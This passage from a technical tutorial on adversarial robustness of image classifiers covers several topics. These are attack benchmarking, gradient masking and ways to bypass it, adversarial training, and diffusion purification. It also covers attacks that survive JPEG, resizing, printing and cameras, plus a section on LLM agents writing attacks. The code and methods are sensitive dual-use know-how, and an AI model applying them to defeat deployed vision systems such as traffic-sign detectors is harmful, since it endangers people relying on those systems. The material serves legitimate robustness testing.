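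### AttackBench: the same attack, different code

An attack can also be weak because it is badly implemented. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Most came from six public libraries, and the rest from the attacks' inventors.

The AttackBench optimality score, which the previous section used to compare attacks, comes from curves of robust accuracy against budget. The smallest successful changes that any attack found give a best-known curve, which reaches zero accuracy at some budget ε₀. The score is then

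(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best-known curve)

with both areas measured up to ε₀. In the five-picture example, Attack 1 is at least as good on every picture, so its curve is the best-known one and ε₀ is 8. Clean accuracy times ε₀ is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The areas are 4.0 for Attack 1 and 4.6 for Attack 2, so Attack 2 scores

(6.4 − 4.6) / (6.4 − 4.0) = 75%

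An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero. The overall score is the average across models. A score near 100% means an attack matches the best of the others in the comparison, but it may still not find the smallest possible change. Adversarial examples that every attack in the comparison misses don't lower the score.

AttackBench enforces its limit of 2,000 passes per picture by wrapping each model in code that counts them. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the best picture the attack finds.

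Auto-PGD under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, is the clearest example of how much the code matters. On CIFAR-10, its original version scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored 26% under the same limit. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starting points, which was five in ART and one in the original. The extra restarts, which normally make an attack stronger, used up the passes that the search needed to try smaller budgets, so the attack stopped early with larger changes than necessary.

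Another default, the loss function, had a similar effect on ImageNet. Under the L∞ norm, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, and a version in the library AdvLib scored 97% with the DLR loss. Neither version had a bug in the ordinary sense, but a tester who ran the weaker one would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors and describe three of them:

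- The original code for the attack that starts from a misclassified picture crashes if it can't find such a starting point for every picture in the batch.
- DeepFool in the Torchattacks library can look for a class number that doesn't exist when it processes a batch.
- Foolbox's FMN attack can make a similar indexing error when it limits how many pixel values may change.

A poor default or a function that returns the wrong picture is more dangerous than an error that stops the program, which a tester will notice, because the program still finishes and prints a believable number. Cinà and colleagues advise testers to audit attack code before they use it. A tester can start by running the code on a public model with a known robust accuracy and checking whether the result comes close to the published figure.

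### Adversarial training

A model can do well under attack for a good reason, too. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains the network on adversarial examples. Mądry's group wrote the aim as two nested problems: find the weights that minimise the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer one is ordinary training. In code, the defence adds one line to the training loop:

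```python
for digits, labels in train_loader:
    attacked = pgd(model, digits, labels, eps=0.3, step=0.01, steps=40)
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    F.cross_entropy(model(attacked), labels).backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights keep changing, and adversarial examples made for earlier weights may no longer fool the network. With the *pgd* function from the previous section, each batch needs 41 forward and backward passes for the attack and one more to update the weights, so training takes about 42 times as much computation. Many researchers use fewer steps to save time.

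When adversarial training works, it moves the decision boundary further from the training images, so an attacker must change an image more to fool the network. The training can also fail, because the network only has to resist the attack it trains against, and it can do that by making its gradients useless to that attack.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking leaves the adversarial examples in place but makes them hard to find by following the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A pixel of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and still does after a tiny change. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, so a gradient attack doesn't change it. But if the attacker raises the pixel by 0.03, to 0.46, it rounds to 0.5. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times as large as the attacker's.

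Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in 2018 that many published defences worked like this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They described three causes, each with its own remedy:

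- **No useful slope.** The defence contains a step such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step in the forward pass but uses a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass.
- **Randomness.** The defence transforms each picture at random, so the gradient changes from run to run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long chain of computations, and the slopes multiply until they are almost zero or enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, which avoids the chain.

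For the rounding defence, the attacker can simply pretend in the backward pass that the rounding isn't there. In PyTorch, this takes one line:

```python
rounded = x + ((x * 10).round() / 10 - x).detach()
```

The result has the rounded value, but *detach* hides the rounding from backpropagation, so the gradient passes straight through.

An attack that takes the defence into account in this way is called adaptive. To write one, the tester has to read the defence's code and work out which step blocks the gradient. That takes expertise, and two testers may get different answers for the same model.

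### What AutoAttack's four attacks each add

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that results would depend less on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is the standard attack, without a step size to choose.
- **Auto-PGD with DLR** still works when large logits flatten the cross-entropy gradient. The current standard version aims at several wrong classes in turn.
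- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest change instead of the highest loss. Like DeepFool, it estimates where the decision boundary lies and moves there, but it also keeps pulling the picture back towards the original.
- **Square Attack** doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where masking stops the other three.

According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured a robust accuracy lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 points.

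The value of the combination is clear in a study of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. TRADES minimises

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β × KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the original picture differ from those for the attacked one. The attack chooses δ to make this difference as large as possible. A larger β gives more weight to robustness and less to clean accuracy.

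In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The two networks in the table differed only in their random seed.

| Test | Accuracy, normal run | Accuracy, unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
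| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack, all four | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A tester who used only PGD would choose the unstable network, because it scores higher than the other network both without an attack and under PGD. Under AutoAttack, it is only about half as robust as the other network. Square Attack accounts for most of the difference. On the unstable network, it fools far more images than any of the gradient attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. In the normal run, Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks.

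Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each combination of settings. They classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, no combination produced more than one unstable run in ten. TRADES is therefore not inherently unsafe, but a tester shouldn't assume that a network is free of masking just because others trained the same way were.

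Li and colleagues think the KL term is responsible. It rewards the network for giving similar outputs before and after the attack, and the network can do this by making the loss surface so jagged that the attack fails to find changes that fool it. In some epochs, the network even classified attacked training pictures more accurately than the originals, which should not happen when an attack works. Some networks later recovered by themselves. Li and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the training pictures when a warning measure gets too high.

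That measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), estimates how much more the loss could rise within the attack's budget. Suppose an attack can change each of two pixels by up to 0.1. It ends with changes of +0.1 and +0.05, and the slopes of the loss at that point are 2 and −1. The first pixel is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. Moving the second from +0.05 to −0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.15, so FOSC is 0.15. A high value means that the attack hasn't converged.

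*Auto-ART* uses FOSC to screen models before it runs expensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask their gradients. But a low FOSC value doesn't rule out masking, because FOSC is also zero when every gradient is zero, as with rounding.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. Auto-ART cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but they also prevent it from adapting to an unusual defence.

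### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is one such defence. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The defence adds noise to each incoming picture to drown out any adversarial perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier.

Defences that add random noise to an image and then clean it are hard to attack with gradients. The noise makes the gradient differ from run to run. The cleaning can take dozens of steps, and backpropagating through all of them needs a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to these two problems, along with vanishing or exploding gradients.

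Early tests avoided the memory problem by approximating the gradient. *ADBM* (2024) explains that the test of DiffPure, the best-known purifier, used an approximation that later researchers found flawed. The error can be large. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) attacked another purifier, GDMP, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. GDMP's robust accuracy was 75.6% when the attack used an approximate gradient and 24.1% when it used the full gradient. The same paper found that AutoAttack was weaker against these defences than plain PGD with gradients averaged over several runs.

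In 2025, Kassis and colleagues released DiffBreak, software that correctly computes gradients through the purifier. *Auto-ART* reports that they found purification fails when the tester both uses correct gradients and samples the randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on several purified copies of a picture didn't prevent this.

DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which a noise remover tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That figure can't be compared with results at 8/255, because the attack limits how different the picture looks instead of how much each pixel changes. *TARO* also presents a new purifier that held up considerably better, but so far that result comes only from the purifier's inventors, and earlier purifiers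 also did well in their inventors' tests.

### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

A claim in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) is a good one to test with these checks. The researchers trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each picture, the network chose a label partly at random and received a reward only if the label was correct. The researchers then compared these networks with ordinary ones of the same design. The table shows results for a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

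| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The paper's headline result, an increase in accuracy from 5.0% to 55.8%, appears only in the L2 PGD test. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network with the same L2 budget reduce the other network's accuracy to 8.3%. This black-box attack is much stronger than the white-box one, so the other network masks its gradients.

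The paper's other figures support the same conclusion without a second network. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an L∞ change of at most 16/255 has an L2 length of at most 3.48, so every picture within that L∞ budget is also within an L2 budget of 3.5. L∞ PGD at 16/255 left the reinforcement-learning network with 4.2% accuracy, so a competent L2 attack at 3.5 should leave it with at most 4.2%, but the paper's L2 attack left it with 65.5%. At least 61 points of the apparent robustness at that budget exist because the L2 attack missed adversarial examples that the L∞ attack found.

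The L2 attack seems to have problems with ordinary networks as well. At a budget of 7.0, which is 14 times the usual L2 budget, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy, while an adversarially trained one kept only 28.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn smoother representations, but this doesn't explain why a defence would make the network so much weaker. A simpler explanation is that the attack searched poorly for adversarial examples on the undefended network.

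Zou and colleagues investigated why PGD fails. In the ordinary network, the gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the network trained with reinforcement learning, the similarity fell to about −0.2. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the gradient unstable. Negative similarity can also occur when the steps are too long and the attack jumps back and forth over a high point in the loss. The attack used a fixed step of 0.3, so a test with smaller steps, or with Auto-PGD under the L2 norm, would help distinguish the two explanations.

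The researchers acknowledge that adversarial examples still exist and that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough, but they see a practical benefit in making attacks harder. That benefit looks small, because an attacker can train an ordinary network and transfer examples from it. The researchers estimate that training takes about 20 minutes for the ordinary network and 300 minutes for the defended one.

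Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is more promising. Under L∞ PGD at 8/255, the combination reached 38.5% accuracy, compared with 25.1% for adversarial training alone. The gap was similar under Square Attack, at 32.4% against 19.6%, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the ordinary ones for 100. The longer training could account for the improvement, since nobody has compared the networks with equal training.

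### How robust the best models are

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models in RobustBench's four rankings with ordinary classifiers to measure how much clean accuracy the defended models lose. The table shows the most robust model in each ranking. The last column gives the average loss across all models in that ranking, relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

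| Ranking | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Average loss for similar designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.28% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.78% | 21.0 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 12.2 | 8.5 |

All four models use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading model still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack. Without an attack, it gets about 640 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, compared with 50 for the best ordinary model.

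Not all of that difference comes from robustness. The best ordinary models are often larger or use a different design, and some were trained on huge additional image datasets. The comparison between similar designs is fairer but still inexact, because for 94 of its 184 models nobody had published a figure for the same design and Bunzel had to use a related one. Where an exact match existed, the average loss ranged from 4 points on CIFAR-10 under L2 to 14 points on CIFAR-100.

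Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how likely an attack is. A photo-sorting program that nobody has a reason to attack would get worse results every day for protection it rarely needs. Losing a few points of accuracy may be reasonable for a content filter that people actively try to evade.

These rankings change slowly, and the newest model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison dates from 2024. Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling well below 100%. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which predicted CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures fool people as well. In those cases, the "wrong" label may fairly describe the altered picture.

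### Can AI agents build the attack?

Because adaptive attacks take so much expert work, researchers have tested whether language models can write them. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of exercise defences but only 37% of real ones.

The test, described in an earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), has 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 from a Google course on evaluating robustness. The course versions use the same kinds of defence, but with code rewritten to be easy to study. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of the pictures. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half the accuracy on the originals. The agent may use any method, so the score depends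 only on the pictures it returns.

The agents worked through four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each stage. It was the best model on real code in that version.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on a picture | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one FGSM step | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

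Agents fail most often before any attack begins, because research code is often messy and hard to run. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in it. Masked gradients caused many of the later failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that added up the pixels. The program ran without errors, but the gradient was useless for an attack. When PGD failed because of masking, the agent never found the right fix.

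In the final version, Claude Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises, with 79% against 75%, but it broke 30% of the real defences, against 13% for the older model. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so agents at the end of 2026 can probably do better.

Published attacks break some of the defences, and a model could have seen those attacks in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't noticeably improve its success rate. That may not hold for newer models that can make better use of such a paper.

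An agent is a cheap additional attacker for someone testing their own classifier. In the earlier version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, plus computing time. The tester can verify in seconds whether the pictures it returns fool the model within the perturbation budget. A failed attempt tells the tester little about the model, because the agent may have got stuck on the code.

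## From the attack code to an image file or a camera

The attacks so far return an array of decimal numbers and pass it straight to the network. A running system usually receives a file or a camera frame and changes the pixels several times before the network reads them, and some of these changes weaken the perturbation.

| Stage | What the perturbation loses | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | Changes smaller than half a level | Count the pixel values that still differ from the original |
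| Saving as PNG | Nothing more | Reload the file and confirm that every value matches |
| Saving as JPEG | Mostly fine detail | Reload the attacked and original pictures and subtract |
| Resizing | Changes that cancel out between neighbouring pixels | Compare the typical change per pixel before and after |
| Cropping | Everything outside the crop | Compare the L2 length inside the crop with the total |
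| Normalising | Nothing, if the constants are right | Convert back to pixels and compare |

JPEG compression and resizing alter the original picture too, so the tester should put both the original and the attacked image through the same processing before subtracting one from the other. Otherwise the difference includes changes that the attack didn't cause.

Kurakin and colleagues use the destruction rate to measure how often a stage undoes an attack. Of the pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the destruction rate is the share that the model classifies correctly again after the stage. If there are 50 such pictures and JPEG compression restores the right label on 20, the destruction rate is 40%. For a targeted attack, the share that keeps the target label is more informative, since a picture can lose that label and still be misclassified.

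### Rounding to 8 bits

An 8-bit image stores only whole levels, from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel has the value 128/255 and the attack adds 0.0015, or 0.38 of a level. The new value, 128.38 levels, rounds back to 128, so the change is lost. Rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5/255, or about 0.002, in the same way.

Rounding does little to an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, because most of its changes are several levels. But it may completely erase an L2 attack on a large picture. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop changes each value by only a third of a level, so every value would round back to its original level.

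Smallest-change attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so, according to *Walking on the Edge* (2019), rounding sometimes moves the picture back into its true class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* therefore counts an attack as successful only if the rounded picture still fools the model. If rounding weakens the attack too much, the method tries changing one pixel value at a time by whole levels.

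Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the share of adversarial examples for the Inception v3 network that still worked after each of three ways of converting them to whole levels.

| Attack | Round to nearest | Drop the decimals | Round along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.07% | 96.07% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 86.19% | 90.87% | 100% |
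| Carlini and Wagner | 24.59% | 82.00% | 96.32% |

Dropping the decimals harms the Carlini and Wagner attack much less than proper rounding does, probably because it enlarges small negative changes. A pixel lowered from 128 to 127.62 becomes 127, while rounding would return it to 128. Converting decimals directly to integers in Python drops the decimals, so a tester who forgets to round may accidentally get a stronger attack.

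The last column shows Zhu and colleagues' remedy. They compute the gradient of the loss once more, then round each value up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This makes the perturbation larger, so the tester has to measure its L2 length again after rounding. If every value in the ImageNet crop moves by a full level instead of a third, the length grows from 0.5 to about 1.5.

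Rounding to the nearest level can also push a perturbation over its L∞ budget. On the 0–255 scale, a budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a pixel changed by the full budget ends up 8 levels from the original. Using a whole number of levels as the budget avoids this.

### JPEG compression

PNG stores the rounded values exactly, but JPEG doesn't. JPEG divides the picture into blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. Suppose it rounds the strength of one fine pattern to a multiple of 40. If the perturbation raises that strength from 0 to 15, the file still stores 0. A lower quality setting makes the rounding coarser.

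*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPEG compression after an FGSM attack raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 23.38% to 45.86%. The model's accuracy without an attack was 79.26%, so compression recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the attack.

The order of compression and attack matters, as accuracy was only 8.46% when the group compressed the pictures before attacking them. They argue that compression moves pictures closer to the decision boundary, which makes them easier to attack. The size of this effect is unclear, because a table in the same paper lists accuracy under ordinary FGSM as 10.03% instead of 23.38%. The comparison also favours the attack on compressed pictures, since its budget is measured from the compressed picture and doesn't include the damage from JPEG.

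Strong compression can also hurt the defender. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance under attack, but with stronger compression, the loss of image quality eventually outweighed the benefit.

### Resizing and cropping

Software normally shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, which cancels out much of a perturbation. Suppose an attack raises or lowers each pixel by 8 levels in a pattern that looks random. Shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width averages 16 pixels into one, which leaves a typical change of 2 levels.

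*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If a perturbation resembles random noise, shrinking each side of the image by a factor of s leaves about 1/s² of the perturbation's average squared change. The paper is about perturbations that people add to their own photographs so that AI image editors can't alter them convincingly. Such editors shrink a 12-megapixel photograph by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.1, and the owner doesn't know which factor will apply. In a test on smaller photographs, a perturbation computed at full size changed the edited picture by 0.157 on a scale of visible difference when the editor didn't shrink the photograph, by 0.077 when it shrank it by a factor of 2, and by 0.044 at a factor of 3. The test was on editors, but shrinking an image for a classifier averages its pixels in the same way.

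If the attacker knows the factor, they can compute the perturbation at the small size and enlarge it by repeating each pixel. With a factor of 4, each value becomes a 4 × 4 block, and averaging the block restores the value. Guo and colleagues prove that no full-size perturbation with the same L∞ budget can do better at that factor, if the loss of sharpness comes from plain averaging and the model responds roughly linearly. At other factors, the blocks don't line up with the areas being averaged, and the effect weakens.

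Cropping is simpler. ResNet-18's standard crop, from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224, removes about 23% of the perturbed area.

### Printing and photographing

A printer and a camera add colour errors, blur, noise and uneven light. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples survive these combined changes. They printed ordinary and attacked ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light. Software used QR codes in the corners of the pages to straighten each photograph and crop out the pictures, and the Inception v3 classifier then labelled them. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. The table shows the results for a budget of 16 levels.

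| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks, so that one-step FGSM survived best and the attack that had worked best on files did worst. Kurakin's group suggests that attacks with repeated steps find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values. Photography itself also caused some errors, since the classifier was 71% to 80% accurate on photographs of unaltered pictures.

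A second test used only pictures that the classifier got wrong with at least 80% confidence after the attack. FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0%. High confidence on the image file is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack will still work through a camera.

To find out which part of the process undid the attacks, the group applied one change at a time to 1,000 images by computer. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks.

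None of these attacks took the printer or camera into account, so the figures are a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. More recent measurements show the problem persists with better equipment. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial stickers for five objects, such as a cup and a stop sign, on two object detectors. Without a sticker, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Stickers added digitally lowered it to 0.66, but the same stickers printed on a $35,000 machine lowered it only to 0.90.

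They also photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive photographs, and the largest single change was about 75 levels. Most of the differences may be tiny, since the count includes changes of one level. Still, an attack that needs exact pixel values can't rely on getting them from a camera.

### Putting the pipeline inside the attack

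The remedy is to attack the whole chain, so the code below treats JPEG compression, resizing and cropping as part of the model. It assumes square colour photographs and a network that normalises its own input.

```python
from torchvision.io import encode_jpeg, decode_jpeg

def jpeg(x, quality):
    levels = (x.detach() * 255).round().to(torch.uint8).cpu()
    loaded = [decode_jpeg(encode_jpeg(p, quality)) for p in levels]
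    return torch.stack(loaded).to(x.device) / 255

class Pipeline(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, model, quality):
        super().__init__()
        self.model, self.quality = model, quality

    def forward(self, x):
        x = x + (jpeg(x, self.quality) - x).detach()          # 1
        x = F.interpolate(x, size=(256, 256), mode="bilinear",
                          antialias=True)                     # 2
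        return self.model(x[..., 16:240, 16:240])             # 3
```

1. Round and compress the picture for real, and let the gradient through with the trick used against the rounding defence in the previous section.
2. Shrink the picture. PyTorch can compute gradients through this step, so it needs no trick.
3. Crop the picture and classify it.

The earlier *pgd* function can attack this model unchanged. The tester should then save the result to a file, run the deployed program on it and compare the logits with those from the attack code. Image libraries decode and resize pictures slightly differently, and a mismatch can make the attack look more effective than it is.

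*DRIFT* (2026) tested how JPEG compression affects an attack on robot-control models that places an adversarial patch in the robot's view. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. Putting JPEG inside the PGD loop brought it back up to 28.7%, still far below the rate without compression.

The same trick works when part of the pipeline is a physical machine. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) printed and photographed their pictures at every step of PGD. They computed the loss from the photograph and applied the gradient to the digital file, reasoning that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. Without an attack, ResNet-50 classified five of six printed pictures correctly. With a budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD reduced that to three, and the new version reduced it to zero. The experiment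 took 113 printouts, but six pictures are too few to give a reliable success rate.

### Expectation over transformation

A fixed pipeline is not enough if the picture arrives differently each time, as it does when somebody walks around an object with a camera. Expectation over transformation (EOT), from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looks for one perturbation that works across many versions of a picture. The attacker chooses a set of random transformations, T, such as rotations and changes in brightness. For a target class t, the attack then solves

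maximise E[log P(t | r(x′))], subject to E[d(r(x′), r(x))] < ε and every value of x′ between 0 and 1

where r is a transformation drawn at random from T, E is the average over those draws, and d is a distance between two pictures. The distance applies after the transformation because that is what the classifier, or a person, would see.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack can estimate it from a few random draws:

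1. Draw several transformations, such as ten random rotations.
2. Apply each one to the current picture and compute the loss.
3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient for each version with respect to the untransformed picture, and average the gradients.
4. Take a step, project the picture back into the budget, and repeat with new draws.

Suppose the slopes for one pixel under three rotations are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.2, so the attack raises the pixel. An attack that used only the second rotation would have lowered it.

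Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives a worked example with a photograph of a cat. Ordinary PGD with a budget of 2/255 made Inception v3 classify the photograph as guacamole, but the attack failed once the picture was rotated by 22.5 degrees. EOT, which averaged over ten random rotations per step, produced a picture that kept the wrong label when rotated. It took 300 steps instead of 100, and so 30 times as many gradient computations. It also used a larger budget, 8/255, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the averaging.

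The full study tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class. Each attacked picture went through 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, noise and brightness changes. On average, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues then made solid objects. They treated rendering a 3D model from a given angle as another transformation, and adjusted the colours on the model's surface. To allow for the printer and the camera, they also varied the lighting, the noise and the strength of each colour. They printed a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints.

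| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The experiment was the first to show that a physical object could stay adversarial from many angles, but it covered only two objects and a classifier whose weights the attackers had. They also chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects instead of sampling them at random.

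EOT doesn't guarantee that an attack will work outside the chosen transformations, and covering a wider range of them generally requires a larger perturbation. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) attacked traffic signs with patches along their edges and reports close to 80% success in photographs when the attacker had the model's weights. Success was similar across viewing angles but fell with distance, as expected, because a distant sign covers fewer pixels and the camera averages away the detail.

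An average over transformations can also hide the ones where an attack is weak. Guo and colleagues found that EOT over many resizing factors worked about equally well up to a factor of 6, with scores of 0.473 to 0.518, but its score dropped to 0.382 at a factor of 8. For some of their photographs, 8 was outside the range the attack was optimized for, which may explain part of the drop. Their alternative uses most of its steps on the factor where the attack is currently weakest, and each step takes the same amount of computation as in EOT. A tester who uses EOT should report the score for the worst transformation as well as the average.

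### A driving system in the cloud

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) attacked a complete system made up of a camera, a network and a server. A small robot car sent JPEG frames to the server, which ran the object detector YOLOv8 to find vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, then sent back speed and steering commands.

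The table shows the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were right) and recall (the share of real objects it found) at ε = 0.04.

| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The paper equates this budget with 8/255, but 0.04 is about 10/255, so the attack was somewhat stronger than the label suggests.

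More importantly, the attack code ran on the server and changed each frame after it arrived. The perturbation never went through the camera, JPEG compression or the network, so the figures don't show whether it would survive them. An attacker with that much access to the server could probably change the steering commands directly. To test what an outside attacker could do, the researchers would have to alter the scene, or the frame before compression.

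The driving tests covered network faults, not altered pictures. The car stopped at all three stop signs on the track with a delay of 100 milliseconds, but missed all three with a delay of 150 milliseconds. The results for lost data are less clear, because the car made every stop with 0.5% of packets lost according to the text, but missed the third according to the table.

The detector's scores are not enough to infer how the car would have driven under attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made more than 70% of detections fail but did not affect the full driving system, which also tracks objects and plans ahead. Missing a stop sign in one frame may not matter if the detector finds it in the next, so a test of a driving system has to measure what the vehicle does.

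## Attacking without access to gradients

An image classifier on the internet usually gives outsiders only black-box access. It returns a list of probabilities or just the top label, because ordinary users need nothing more and most owners keep the network private. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) add in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that deployed systems rarely return even the probabilities.

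Testers run black-box attacks on their own models mainly to find out how much effort an outsider would need. They usually measure that effort by the number of queries, where one query is one image sent to the model and one answer received.

### Transfer from a substitute model

An outsider can attack a different network, called a substitute, and send the resulting pictures to the target. With a borrowed pretrained network as the substitute, this takes one query per picture:

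```python
x_adv = pgd(substitute, x, y, eps=8/255, step=2/255, steps=20)
fooled = target(x_adv).argmax(1) != y
```

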